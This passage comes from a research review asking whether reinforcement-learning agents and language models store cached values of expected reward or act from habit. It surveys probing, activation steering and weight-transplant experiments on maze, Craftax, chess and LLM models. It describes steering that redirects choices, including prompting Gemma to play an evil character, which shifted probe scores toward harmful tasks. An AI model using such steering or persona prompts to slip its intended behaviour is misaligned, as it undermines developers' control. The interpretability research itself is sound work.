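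In principle, a good policy could discard value altogether. Garcin and colleagues describe an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. It earns reward for correct decisions, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. Suppose each correct decision earns 1 and the agent makes no mistakes. Its expected reward is then 10 with ten parts left and 1 with one part left, but in both cases it should accept the current part if it is good. The right choice depends only on whether that part is defective, so the policy can ignore the number of parts left, which is all the critic needs to predict expected reward.

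The networks in the experiments were far from this ideal, since they kept most of the value information whether or not they needed it. But the example shows why an excellent policy can contain no value information for a probe to decode, as we would expect from direct policy learning.

A policy network can be trained to predict value even when it is separate from the value network. Phasic policy gradient, another algorithm in the study, periodically trains the policy network to predict value through an extra output, because this can improve the features it learns. Researchers who find value in such a policy are therefore detecting something its designers trained it to predict.

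### Edits that redirect a maze agent

None of these results shows that a policy acts on expected reward. The best-known attempt to change what a game-playing policy pursues is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). They studied a network of 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five-square region in the top-right corner. When Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

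The agent's habit-like move to the empty corner is consistent with all the accounts. Every reward in training came from that region, so cached values would be high there. The agent had also moved toward it thousands of times, which would build habit strength. The cheese had moved but kept its value, so this was not a devaluation test.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these maps and identified 11 channels whose activity peaked where the cheese was. They then copied the activity of these channels from one maze into another and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

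They could also redirect the agent by hand. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5 often made the agent head for the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure control, they calculated the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to a target square. Averaged over the squares of 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Because the probabilities multiply along a path, an agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.647 completes a ten-step path without a detour 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695.

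Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The edits worked best for squares near the agent's usual route to the top-right corner.

These channels clearly affect behaviour and visibly encode a place, but they probably don't encode value. Cheese was always worth 10, so training didn't require the network to distinguish large rewards from small ones. Researchers could train a similar agent with two foods, worth 1 and 5, and check whether the more valuable food produced a higher peak in these channels. They would have to make the foods equally visible and give the agent equal practice at reaching each.

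A second experiment also provides evidence against value encoding. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the fork, but adding it had no effect. If the vector encoded how much the cheese was worth, adding it should have made the cheese more attractive, at least in mazes where the agent usually passed the cheese by. If it encodes the presence of cheese at a certain place, adding it gives the network no new information. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

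The agent's choices at the fork fit this interpretation. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether it would reach the cheese, with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict its choice even after they accounted for the number of steps between them. Expected reward depends on the number of steps, because later reward counts for less and walls make routes longer. An agent choosing by an accurate value estimate would therefore have no reason to prefer cheese that is close by on the other side of a wall, though an agent whose approach is triggered by seeing cheese nearby might well prefer it.

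Still, "trigger" is too simple a description if it means a fixed response to a sight, because the same peak in a channel leads to different moves depending on the walls and the agent's position, and a peak in a new place can draw the agent there. The channels seem to supply a goal location to some process that finds a way toward it, while nearness to the goal affects whether the agent pursues it at all. Goal-directed control requires information about both where an outcome is and what it is worth now, and nobody has looked for the latter here.

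A devaluation test would have to give the network a way to perceive the change, because its weights are frozen and it sees only the maze. For example, researchers could train an agent on several foods, with a coloured border around the maze whenever one of them earned nothing, and then show that border with cheese for the first time. If the agent avoided the cheese, they could check whether the peaks at its location had shrunk or whether something later in the network had stopped responding to them. If it kept going to the cheese, they would need to show that it had understood the border before calling this a habit.

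### Goals that may be stored in weights

Probes and steering yielded nothing useful in another game, Craftax, but changing a few weights altered the agent's behavior. Craftax is a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft, in which players earn reward for achievements such as collecting materials and making tools. The experimenters used PPO to train a transformer with about 5 million weights, then fitted linear probes for the goals it might be pursuing at each moment.

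The probes of the network were accurate, but probes fitted to the agent's input were just as accurate. An agent's surroundings and possessions usually make its next step obvious, so a probe can predict the likely goal from the input alone. Steering the network along the probes' directions also failed to make the agent pursue other goals.

The experimenters then trained copies of the agent further, each with a different reward, such as one for killing cows. They copied some of the changed weights into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough to make the original do as well on the new task as the copy trained for it.

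This is how a network might behave if its cached values existed only in its weights. In the earlier example, a value probe fails on new cues, but changing one weight would change how readily the agent presses. The Craftax agent could similarly have weights that determine how attractive an action is when a cow or coal is nearby.

But the same weights could equally well hold learned preferences or simple links from situation to action. The experimenters lean toward goal-dependent reflexes, because they found no general mechanism they could direct toward a goal of their choice. Each transplant worked for only one task. Most of those tasks had earned reward during the original training, so the agent already had the necessary skills, and a small change may have been enough to make it use them more.

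Reading stored values from a transplant is also difficult because the new training created the difference between the copy and the original. The transplant shows how small a change can redirect the agent, but not what the original weights encoded.

Varying the level of reward could help here, as it did for activations. Suppose researchers train one copy of an agent where mining coal earns 4 and leaving it earns 3, and another copy where these earn 1 and 0. Both copies should prefer mining about equally, but their cached values should differ. The researchers then transplant each set of changed weights and offer the agent a choice that neither copy met in training, between going to the coal and going to a different site worth 2. If the agent goes to the coal after the first transplant but not after the second, the transplanted weights probably encode the level of reward as well as the preference.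 A null result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might be unable to use a value learned at one site when choosing between sites.

### Value and policy in chess networks

Chess networks let researchers compare a policy with a value estimate for the same position. Leela Chess Zero, a program that learns by playing against itself, has a transformer that feeds two outputs. The policy output learns to predict which moves a search will favour, and the value output learns to predict the result of the game.

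*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) tests this network on puzzles in which the policy misses a winning move. In these positions the value output agreed with the policy and did not reflect the win either. In the language models studied by Luo and colleagues, by contrast, a probe often ranked the moves correctly while the model chose a worse one.

The agreement is less informative than it looks, because the value of a position depends on what the policy will do there:

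V(s) = Σ π(a|s) V(s′)

Here s′ is the position after move a. Suppose the policy plays the winning move 5% of the time, reaching a position with a 90% chance of winning, and otherwise plays moves that leave a 30% chance. The value of the current position is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.33. A network that had learned this value perfectly would output 0.33 and would seem not to have detected the win, even if its output for the position after the winning move was 0.9. Researchers have to compare the values of individual moves to find out whether a network encodes the right values but fails to use them.

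*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* uses a linear probe on a 270-million-weight chess transformer to detect absolute pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing its own king to capture. The probe performed much better than controls that used the raw board, an untrained network or random labels. Patching along the pin direction changed the network's value prediction, but controls, including a placebo direction for a broader concept, made the effect on behaviour harder to interpret. The network is designed to predict value, so the result doesn't show that a policy would develop a value prediction by itself.

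### Networks that only imitate

A network trained only to imitate has neither a critic nor any reward to learn from. Suppose its policy is a softmax over preferences, with one preference for each move. Each time training shows it a player's move a in position s, the preferences change as they would under REINFORCE with the reward always set to 1. The preference for that move grows by α(1 − π(a|s)), and the quantity 1 − π(a|s) is an action prediction error. This makes imitation the closest common form of machine learning to the value-free account, because how often a move appears matters and what it earned doesn't. If a value probe succeeded in such a network, and editing the value changed its moves, then learning without reward would not guarantee a policy without value. (Human players do choose moves for what they expect to gain, so the moves they play most often also tend to be good ones.)

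*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this experiment. It studies Maia-2, a network trained to predict the chess moves of human players at a given rating. For the same position and with the same weights, Maia-2 may predict a blunder when given a low rating and the best move when given a high one. The paper collects more than a million such positions, defining a blunder as a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points compared with the best move.

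Linear probes fitted at each of 11 rating levels for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were right about 96% of the time on average. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between ratings. The network encoded threats almost equally well whether it was about to predict a blunder or the best move.

Next they retrained only the final layer, separately for each concept. This layer turns activations into move scores and holds 8.2% of the network's weights. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. In another test they left the final layer unchanged and amplified internal features related to the concept, which raised the share to 42.7%. Amplifying random features gave 16.3%.

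The retrained final layer is in effect a linear probe for the best move. Its success shows that the activations contain enough information to find that move, even when the original network predicts a blunder. But finding a good move doesn't require an estimate of expected reward, and the 172 concepts describe the board, not the chance of winning. A layer can learn to move a threatened queen without any estimate of the queen's value. The positions were also ones where the network already found the best move at high ratings, so the activations were especially likely to contain the information.

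When the network predicts that a weak player will blunder, it is doing what it was trained to do, so the blunder is not a habit that has outlived its purpose. A gap between the information in a network and the move it makes can therefore result from the training objective. Researchers would have to rule this out before treating such a gap as evidence of habit.

Player skill also complicates the search for a value representation in a model trained to imitate games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a language model that learned chess by predicting the next character in game records. Linear probes recovered the board position and the players' skill from its activations. Adding a vector for high skill to those activations raised the model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish by up to 2.6 times in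 games that began with 20 random moves. One explanation is that random moves resemble beginners' play, so the model keeps playing like a beginner unless the added vector counteracts this.

A probe trained to predict game results from an imitator's activations could do fairly well by reading the players' skill instead of the value of the position. Before a game starts, a player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score about 0.76 points, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. Skill also affects the model's moves, so steering along the probe's direction might improve play even if the probe hasn't found value. Researchers looking for value in an imitator should compare positions from games between equally rated players, and check that the readout changes when a single move turns a winning position into a losing one.

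## Expected reward in language models

A language model begins much like the chess imitators, by learning to predict what people wrote. Developers then usually train it on reward, for example 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. It can also learn about rewards from the text in its prompt, without a change to its weights. A probe for expected reward may pick up information from any of these sources, and not all of them could produce a habit.

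### Values in the prompt and values in the weights

Suppose a prompt describes a lever and lists ten presses, each of which earned a pellet worth 1. A model that reads the list can estimate what the next press will earn. If it updated its estimate as a cached-value learner does, starting from zero with α = 0.1, the estimate would reach about 0.65. But the estimate would exist only in the activations the model computes while processing this prompt, so it would be lost in a new conversation that starts without the list.

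Training on reward changes the weights, which the model uses in every conversation. A model that was rewarded for pressing during training may keep pressing in conversations that never mention the training. A cached-value habit can therefore carry over to a new conversation only if the value is stored in the weights.

A value formed within a prompt could still go out of date before the prompt ends. Suppose the text goes on to state that pellets are now worthless. A transformer has access to all ten trials, so it can combine them with the new statement and work out that pressing is worth 0. If it reused a number it had computed after the tenth trial, it would still estimate 0.65 and keep pressing. Researchers could test for such a short-lived cached value by putting a whole devaluation experiment into one prompt, but a positive result wouldn't show that training creates habits. (Schulz and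 Scheuber's told copy, which has only a description of the reward training in its prompt, can't have a cached value from that training either.)

### Learning from reward within a prompt

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied values formed within a prompt. They had the open model Llama 3 70B play a two-step game. In each round it chose left or right to reach a state called Apple or Orange, which earned nothing, then chose left or right again and received a reward. Unlike in Gillan and colleagues' game, the same choices always led to the same results. The model played 100 separate runs of 30 rounds, with random moves in the first seven rounds of each so that it saw a range of outcomes. Llama 3 70B earned much more than chance and often found the best policy, while a version with 8 billion weights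 stayed near chance.

Demircan and colleagues fitted three models to Llama's choices and scored each by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives those choices higher probability.

| Model of Llama's choices | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2,729 |
| Q-learning that counts only immediate reward | 2,864 |
| Repetition of past choices | 5,745 |

The short-sighted learner does worse because the first choice in a round never earns an immediate reward, so the learner has no basis for preferring Apple or Orange. Llama's choices evidently depended on the later reward.

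The repetition model's score is evidence against a Llama that merely repeats its most common choice, but habit strength could still contribute alongside value. A model that gave each option a probability of one half would score 0.693 per choice, or at most about 4,160 for all 6,000 choices, and the repetition model did far worse. If researchers could adjust how strongly past choices influence the next one, the model would never have to do worse than guessing, because they could set that influence to zero. A better test would be to add habit strength, H, to the Q-learning model and check whether the fit improves. Direct policy learning is also still possible, since a Q-learning model can fit the choices of an agent that stores no values.

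Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine the network's internal activity. At each layer, Llama represents each word or piece of a word with 8,192 numbers, and one number often contributes to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild these numbers as a sum of features, with a penalty that keeps most features at or near zero for any one input. The features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers.

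The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 layers and compared the features with the quantities in their Q-learning model. A feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the model's prediction error, and it also jumped when they changed the rewards or the routes partway through a run. That correlation accounts for about a third of the variation, and it was the best match among many features, so it may be partly due to chance. A feature that encoded only the size of the latest reward would also correlate with prediction error, because the error is that reward minus the expected one.

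The experimenters then set this prediction-error feature to zero before each choice. Llama earned less, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. As a control, they switched off whichever feature in the same layer correlated least with prediction error, and this didn't make the choices less like Q-learning. When they set the prediction-error feature to −10, features in later layers followed Q-values and prediction errors less closely. The prediction-error feature therefore seems to matter for learning within the prompt, though the control is weak if the other feature was hardly active to begin with.

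A second task gives better evidence against pure repetition. Llama was given records of 50 Q-learning agents navigating a five-by-five grid and had to predict their moves. Its predictions were less accurate in a control that kept the same moves but made the rewards random. A value-free habit rule would do equally well in both cases because it counts only moves, so the rewards in the text must have influenced Llama's predictions. But they need not have done so through learned values. An agent that keeps heading for a square that carries a penalty looks erratic, and a model trained on human text may predict an erratic agent's moves less confidently.

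In the grid task, Llama's features tracked the Q-values of the agents whose moves it was reading, while Llama earned no reward. In a third task, Llama read a random walk around a network of connected places, with no rewards, and some of its features tracked errors in predicting which places would come next. A language model can contain signals that look like reward learning when the reward is someone else's or when there is none. Researchers who find such a signal have to show that it concerns the model's own reward before they treat it as a possible source of habit.

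### A probe for the chance of a correct answer

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for values that don't depend on a record of rewards in the prompt. They mostly studied small open models answering maths and science questions, including some trained with reward for correct answers. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward partway through an answer, V(s), is the chance that the finished answer will be correct.

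Their probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer. It reads the activations at one layer of the language model at each step of an answer. Training the probe reduces the squares of two kinds of error:

V(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}) between successive steps

r − V(s_T) at the end of the answer

Here r is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The discount factor is so close to 1 that it makes almost no difference. If the probe's estimates are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and the answer is correct, the errors are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Xu and colleagues trained the probe this way because a probe fitted directly to the final result could rely on fixed properties of the question.

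Xu and colleagues next removed most of the probe's inputs. They ranked the coordinates, the individual numbers in the layer's activations, by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe, and cut off the lowest-ranked ones. The probe's accuracy hardly fell, even when less than 1% of the coordinates remained. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons.

They then tested whether the model depends on these value coordinates. In a 7-billion-weight model trained on reward, they zeroed the top 1% of value coordinates in one layer at a time and measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. The unedited model solved 75.2%.

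| Layer edited | Accuracy without the value coordinates | Accuracy without random coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

Zeroing random coordinates left average accuracy at about 74.6%. Zeroing coordinates chosen by a probe for the next word, which is unrelated to reward, also made almost no difference. In layer 2, zeroing the value coordinates lowered accuracy on two other reasoning tests, from 93.0% to 52.8% and from 82.2% to 66.2%. Factual recall changed little, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

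General damage to the network would explain the striking drop on maths more easily than the loss of an estimate of success, V(s). Since V(s) doesn't rank the possible next steps, a model without it might give up too early or spend too long on hopeless problems, but it should still be able to do algebra.

The factual tests don't rule out damage, because their answers are short. Suppose the edit causes a fatal error once every 500 words on average. A 300-word solution would then avoid one about 55% of the time, which would bring 75.2% down to about 41%, while a five-word answer would avoid one 99% of the time. A better control would use long answers that need no judgement about success, such as copying a passage or following a fixed series of steps.

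Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary. They warn that value coordinates may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations, which can disrupt a network when removed. They also leave open whether probes trained on different sets of answers would identify the same coordinates. To check the first concern, they tried four other ways of selecting unusually large or influential parts of layer 2. The most damaging of these reduced MATH500 accuracy to 65.8%, while removing the value coordinates reduced it to 37.0%. So large activations alone probably don't explain the result in layer 2, but these controls didn't cover layer 5, where the model lost almost all its ability.

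Question length alone also predicts whether a model will answer correctly, though less well on average than the value probe. Xu and colleagues scored several predictors by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. Before the model had written any of its answer, the value coordinates averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. Question length averaged 0.62, and it beat the value coordinates on both sets for the smallest model. The value coordinates also had a slight advantage because their figure uses whichever amount of pruning worked best. Much of what the probe measures before the answer begins could therefore be how hard the question looks.

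The AUC is mostly above 0.8 at the end of an answer. By then the answer is in the text, so the network may just be encoding signs of a mistake. Points partway through the answer are more useful for studying expectations, as are comparisons between answers to the same question, which hold difficulty constant.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that models don't fully use this information. They trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph of an answer changed the chance of success. They then had the model write four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one that the probe rated highest. Across three models, average MATH500 accuracy was 72.3% with this method, compared with 66.1% when they kept a random candidate. The probe should have helped much less if the models had already been choosing their next steps by the same estimate. Luo and colleagues found the same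 gap between representing information and using it in models navigating a grid.

### Whether the readout follows the reward

In these models, the chance of a correct answer equals the expected reward, because a correct answer always earned 1 and a wrong one 0. But reading out that chance from a network doesn't show that the network represents what the policy was rewarded for, because it could represent the chance of being correct without ever having learned from reward. Text about hard problems differs from text about easy ones, for instance in how often it contains mistakes, so information about difficulty can help a model predict text.

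Xu and colleagues looked for value coordinates in a base model, before any reward training, and in two models that other developers had made from it using different kinds of reward training. When they kept the top 1% of coordinates in each model, the base model shared about 44% of its selected coordinates with each of the others, compared with 1% expected by chance. (They report the overlap as a share of the combined set, 0.28 to 0.29.) The two reward-trained models shared slightly fewer coordinates with each other than with the base model. So reward training apparently didn't create most of these coordinates. But the overlap could also arise because coordinates with large activations stay in the same positions in models with a common origin.

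Varying the size of the reward would separate correctness from expected reward. Suppose a model trains on algebra questions, where a correct answer earns 4 points and a wrong one earns 3, and on geometry questions, where a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. A correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one in both subjects. If the model gets 80% of each right, its expected reward is 3.8 for algebra and 0.8 for geometry. A probe for the chance of success would give the same reading in both subjects, while a probe for a cached value would give a higher reading for algebra.

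A stronger test, still missing, would change what is rewarded and check whether the readout and the behaviour follow. Suppose training rewards correct answers, and the model learns to check its work at length because this catches mistakes. Researchers fit the probe and then leave it unchanged. In one version of the test, they continue training but now reward short answers to geometry questions, whether or not they are right. A readout of expected reward should start predicting brevity in geometry and still predict correctness in algebra. If it keeps predicting correctness in both subjects, it probably never tracked reward. Algebra serves as a check that retraining hasn't moved the information to where the old probe can't read it.

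In a devaluation test, researchers would leave the model's weights unchanged and state in the prompt that only brevity counts from now on. Retraining doesn't qualify as such a test because it gives the model new experience of reward. For the same reason, researchers would withhold all scores during the test. They would check separately that the model can apply the new rule, for example by having it choose which of two finished answers would score higher.

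If the model still checks its geometry at length, reading out the value of checking compared with stopping can help explain why, as it would for the agent with 40 cues. If a cached value were producing the checking, the readout would still be high, so a drop would suggest another cause.

### What training without a critic leaves behind

Many developers now train language models on reward without a critic. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. Each answer gets a training signal

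(r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and training makes answers with a positive signal more likely. In the algebra example, a group with four correct answers and one wrong one earns 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. The mean is 3.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the signals are 0.5 for each correct answer and −2 for the wrong one. A similar group in geometry earns 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the signals are again 0.5 and −2.

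The policy therefore receives no information about the level of reward, and multiplying all the rewards for a question by five wouldn't change the training signals either. GRPO can teach a model which of its answers to a question are better, but not that algebra earns more reward than geometry. If a probe read 3.8 for algebra and 0.8 for geometry after such training, the information would have to come from elsewhere, such as a description of the rewards in the prompt. This makes a GRPO-trained model a useful comparison for models whose training exposes the policy to reward levels.

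Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that such training is still "not value-free". To update a network, the learning algorithm works backward from the result and computes how a change in each activation would have affected that result. Asadulaev and colleagues first analyse a simplified model in which the network outputs continuous quantities instead of separate words. In that model, the signal passed back to each step equals, on average, ∂V/∂s, the slope of expected reward with respect to the network's state. With real words the match is approximate, and their bound on the error shrinks as the model becomes more certain of its next word.

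But ∂V/∂s doesn't determine V, because adding 3 to every reward raises V by 3 everywhere and leaves ∂V/∂s unchanged. The signal also exists only while the algorithm is updating the weights. Like the "volatile" estimates that Fox and Loewenstein describe, it can shape the policy without leaving behind a value that a probe could read.

Training with a critic doesn't guarantee a detailed value either. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained the kind of critic that PPO uses on a fixed language model's answers to maths problems. They estimated the true chance of success at about 5,000 points partway through answers by having the model finish from each point 20 times and counting the correct results. On new problems, the critic's estimates were off by 0.161 on average, compared with 0.164 when every point in an answer was given the average success rate for its question. The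 critic had learned roughly how hard each question was, but very little about how well a particular answer was going.

In Sokoban, by contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues decoded a critic's estimate almost perfectly, and that estimate closely tracked how much of the route remained. A language model's critic may not be as good a target for a probe. If its output mostly reflects question difficulty, a probe that reproduces that output will mostly detect question difficulty too.

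Chen and colleagues used the language model's own activations to estimate expected reward. They averaged the rewards of other answers to the same question, giving more weight to answers whose activations were similar at the point of interest. This was more accurate than the group average in every subject they tested. The activations must therefore contain some information about how well an answer is going, even though no probe was trained to extract it. That information may not be a value estimate, because two answers that have followed the same steps so far will have similar activations and similar prospects whether or not the network estimates those prospects.

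### Probes for preferences

Other studies have probed for what language models prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each of 500 outcomes a utility, which is a number for how much the model prefers it. In their formula, outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model prefers x to y with probability

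Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. They also trained linear probes to predict these utilities from a model's activations when it read a single outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted to the choices themselves.

Only differences between utilities matter in this formula, as with the Elo scores of Brown and Young's maze agents, so the choices don't determine the utilities' absolute level. More importantly, the utilities aren't cached values, because a cached value has to estimate reward that the model has received, and the models had never been rewarded with outcomes such as parrots. The utilities summarise how a model answers questions about outcomes, and it could have learned those answers from human opinions in its training text.

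A linear probe fitted to comparisons has a similar limitation. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tried to read from a language model's activations which of two replies a person had preferred. With activations h₁ and h₂ for the two replies, a linear probe on their difference computes

w·(h₁ − h₂) = w·h₁ − w·h₂

The left side looks like a direct comparison, and the right side looks like a separate score for each reply followed by a subtraction. Since they are equal, such a probe can't show whether the network scores the options separately, as a cached-value agent would, or only represents how they compare. Kirin's results also give reason to be cautious about high accuracies. A first version of the work reported 95.2% for a small neural network probe and 84.5% for a linear one, but these fell to about 65% and 61% when Kirin measured them again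 on the same model and data.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that models use such a readout. They had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, repeatedly choose which of two tasks to carry out, and fitted a utility to each task. Linear probes trained on 4,000 tasks predicted the utilities of 1,000 other tasks with correlations of 0.87 and 0.94. When they held out whole topics, such as maths or fiction, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe on the output of a separate text-encoding network did less well, so the preference probes used more than that network's encoding of the tasks.

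Gilg and colleagues then changed the models' preferences through the prompt. When they added an instruction such as "you adore cheese", the readout for tasks about cheese changed along with the model's choices, and the predicted and actual shifts had a correlation of about 0.95. They also told Gemma to play an evil character and compared the probe's scores for harmful and harmless tasks on the same topics. On average, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 lower without the instructions and 1.15 higher with them. The probe on the separate text network scored harmful tasks lower in both cases.

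These changes required no new training and no new experience of reward. A cached value for cheese tasks would not have changed until the model had done some of them and received a reward. The readout therefore behaves more like the current evaluation that goal-directed control needs, at least for the preferences that a prompt can change. It could also be a mixture, in which the prompt adjusts a default value stored in the weights. To find such a default, researchers would have to look for cases where the prompt changes a task's worth but the readout stays the same.

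Gilg and colleagues changed which of two tasks Gemma chose by adding the probe's direction to the activations for the words describing one task and subtracting it from those for the other. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 0.01 with the strongest edit against it to about 0.99 with the strongest edit in its favour. The edits were at most 6% of the typical size of the activations, and random directions of the same size had no effect. An edit has to change the difference between the options to test whether values guide a choice, and this one does. Luo and colleagues steered along value probes in other tasks and saw only limited, inconsistent effects.

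The direction's effect on choices is clearer than what it encodes. The same probe also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma, without being trained to. It may detect a general representation of good and bad that covers both truth and attractive tasks. If so, a probe for the chance of a correct answer and a probe for preference could partly measure the same thing, and neither result would show that the network stores expected reward.

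Williams raises a similar concern in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) about studies that look for something like pleasure and pain in language models. In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Ren and colleagues placed transcripts of conversations in a model's prompt as if it had taken part in them, then asked the model which conversation had made it happier. Linear probes predicted 82.9% of the answers, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the answers. Williams points out that the activations could encode a preference, a judgement about what is valuable, or beliefs about the feelings of a character the model is playing. Any of these could produce consistent answers and a successful probe.

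### A direction that reward training recruits

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) links reward training most directly to such a representation. Han and colleagues trained several language models to move through mazes described in text, with squares marked by emojis that had no obvious good or bad associations. One emoji earned a reward, another a penalty, and a third, which marked ordinary path squares, a very small penalty. They averaged the activations from paths that ended on the rewarded emoji and subtracted the average from other paths, then did the same for the penalised emoji. The two resulting directions were almost exact opposites.

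Outside the mazes, as Williams describes, these directions tracked whether a model answered maths problems correctly, and steering toward the penalty direction made models refuse more, backtrack more and report less confidence in their answers. Steering had the same effects on models that had never trained in a maze. Han and colleagues conclude that reward training connected the maze to an existing direction that represents how well things are going for the model's goals.

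The effects also largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example outputs, replaced reward training. Supervised fine-tuning provides no reward to store, so a direction that looks like expected reward can become tied to a new task without any reward from that task. Finding the direction in a trained model is therefore weak evidence for a cached value. It doesn't favour a value-free habit either, because a network can represent how well things are going and still act on the basis of past repetition.

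A modified maze could test this. The model would get equal practice reaching two emojis, one worth a reward of 1 and the other worth 5. If it caches their values, the emoji worth 5 should lie further along the direction than the emoji worth 1. An experimenter could then tell the model in a prompt that the emoji worth 5 now earns nothing, and give no feedback on its later moves. The model is probably acting on an outdated value, or on a preference that reward strengthened, if it still heads for that emoji, the readout stays high, and lowering the readout makes it turn away.

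## Predicted outcomes and plans in trained policies

An estimate of reward doesn't identify which reward is coming. Of the accounts compared so far, only goal-directed control needs that information, because the agent must link the lever to the pellets to work out that pressing the lever becomes pointless when the pellets lose their value.

Decoding the outcome from a network doesn't rule out habit, because the prediction may not affect whether the agent presses the lever. For example, some activations might predict the pellet while others trigger a press whenever the lever is in view, with no connection between the two. A probe would find the prediction on every trial, but the agent would keep pressing after the pellets lost their value. Training can easily produce predictions that don't affect the agent's actions. A critic that shares the network may require them to estimate reward, and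 designers sometimes train a policy to predict its surroundings because this improves its features.

Habits also make an agent's own future easier to predict. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to find food and water and avoid predators in a simulated world of 96 × 96 squares. A decoder could predict an agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead from its recurrent memory, and they take this as a strong indicator of planning. But if an agent follows a familiar route out of habit, a decoder can also learn to predict where it will be in 50 steps from its current position and direction. They do not report editing the forecast to test whether the agent uses it.

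### A stored forecast of what comes next

An agent can pass the devaluation test without planning at the time of choice. Carvalho and colleagues describe how, using the successor representation, a stored forecast of which states follow. For each action a in a state s, the agent stores M(s,a,s′), the expected number of future visits to each state s′, with later visits counting for less. It separately stores R(s′), what each state is worth, and multiplies the two when it needs a value:

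Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s′) R(s′)

Suppose pressing a lever immediately yields a pellet with probability 0.8 and juice with probability 0.2. Both are worth 1, and waiting is worth 0.5. Pressing is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, so the agent presses. After the pellets make it ill, their value drops to 0 and the value of pressing drops to 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The agent switches to waiting without having pressed again. A cached-value agent that had stored only the total of 1 would keep pressing.

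The successor representation adjusts immediately when the value of an outcome changes, but not when an action starts leading to different outcomes. Suppose the experimenter now rewires the lever so that it brings juice 80% of the time. Pressing is now worth 0.8, but the agent still values it at 0.2 based on its old forecast, so it waits. If it learns forecasts from prediction errors with α = 0.1, it needs seven presses, on average, before its forecast of juice exceeds 0.5, and it has little reason to press while it expects more from waiting.

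An agent that relies on a successor representation can miss a change in outcome even after seeing part of the changed sequence. Suppose pressing a lever opens the door to a room with a food dispenser, and the agent, placed directly in the room, finds that the dispenser now gives juice. An agent that plans step by step can combine "press opens door" with "room gives juice". The successor representation doesn't store the steps separately, so it still predicts food after a lever press until the agent goes through the whole sequence again.

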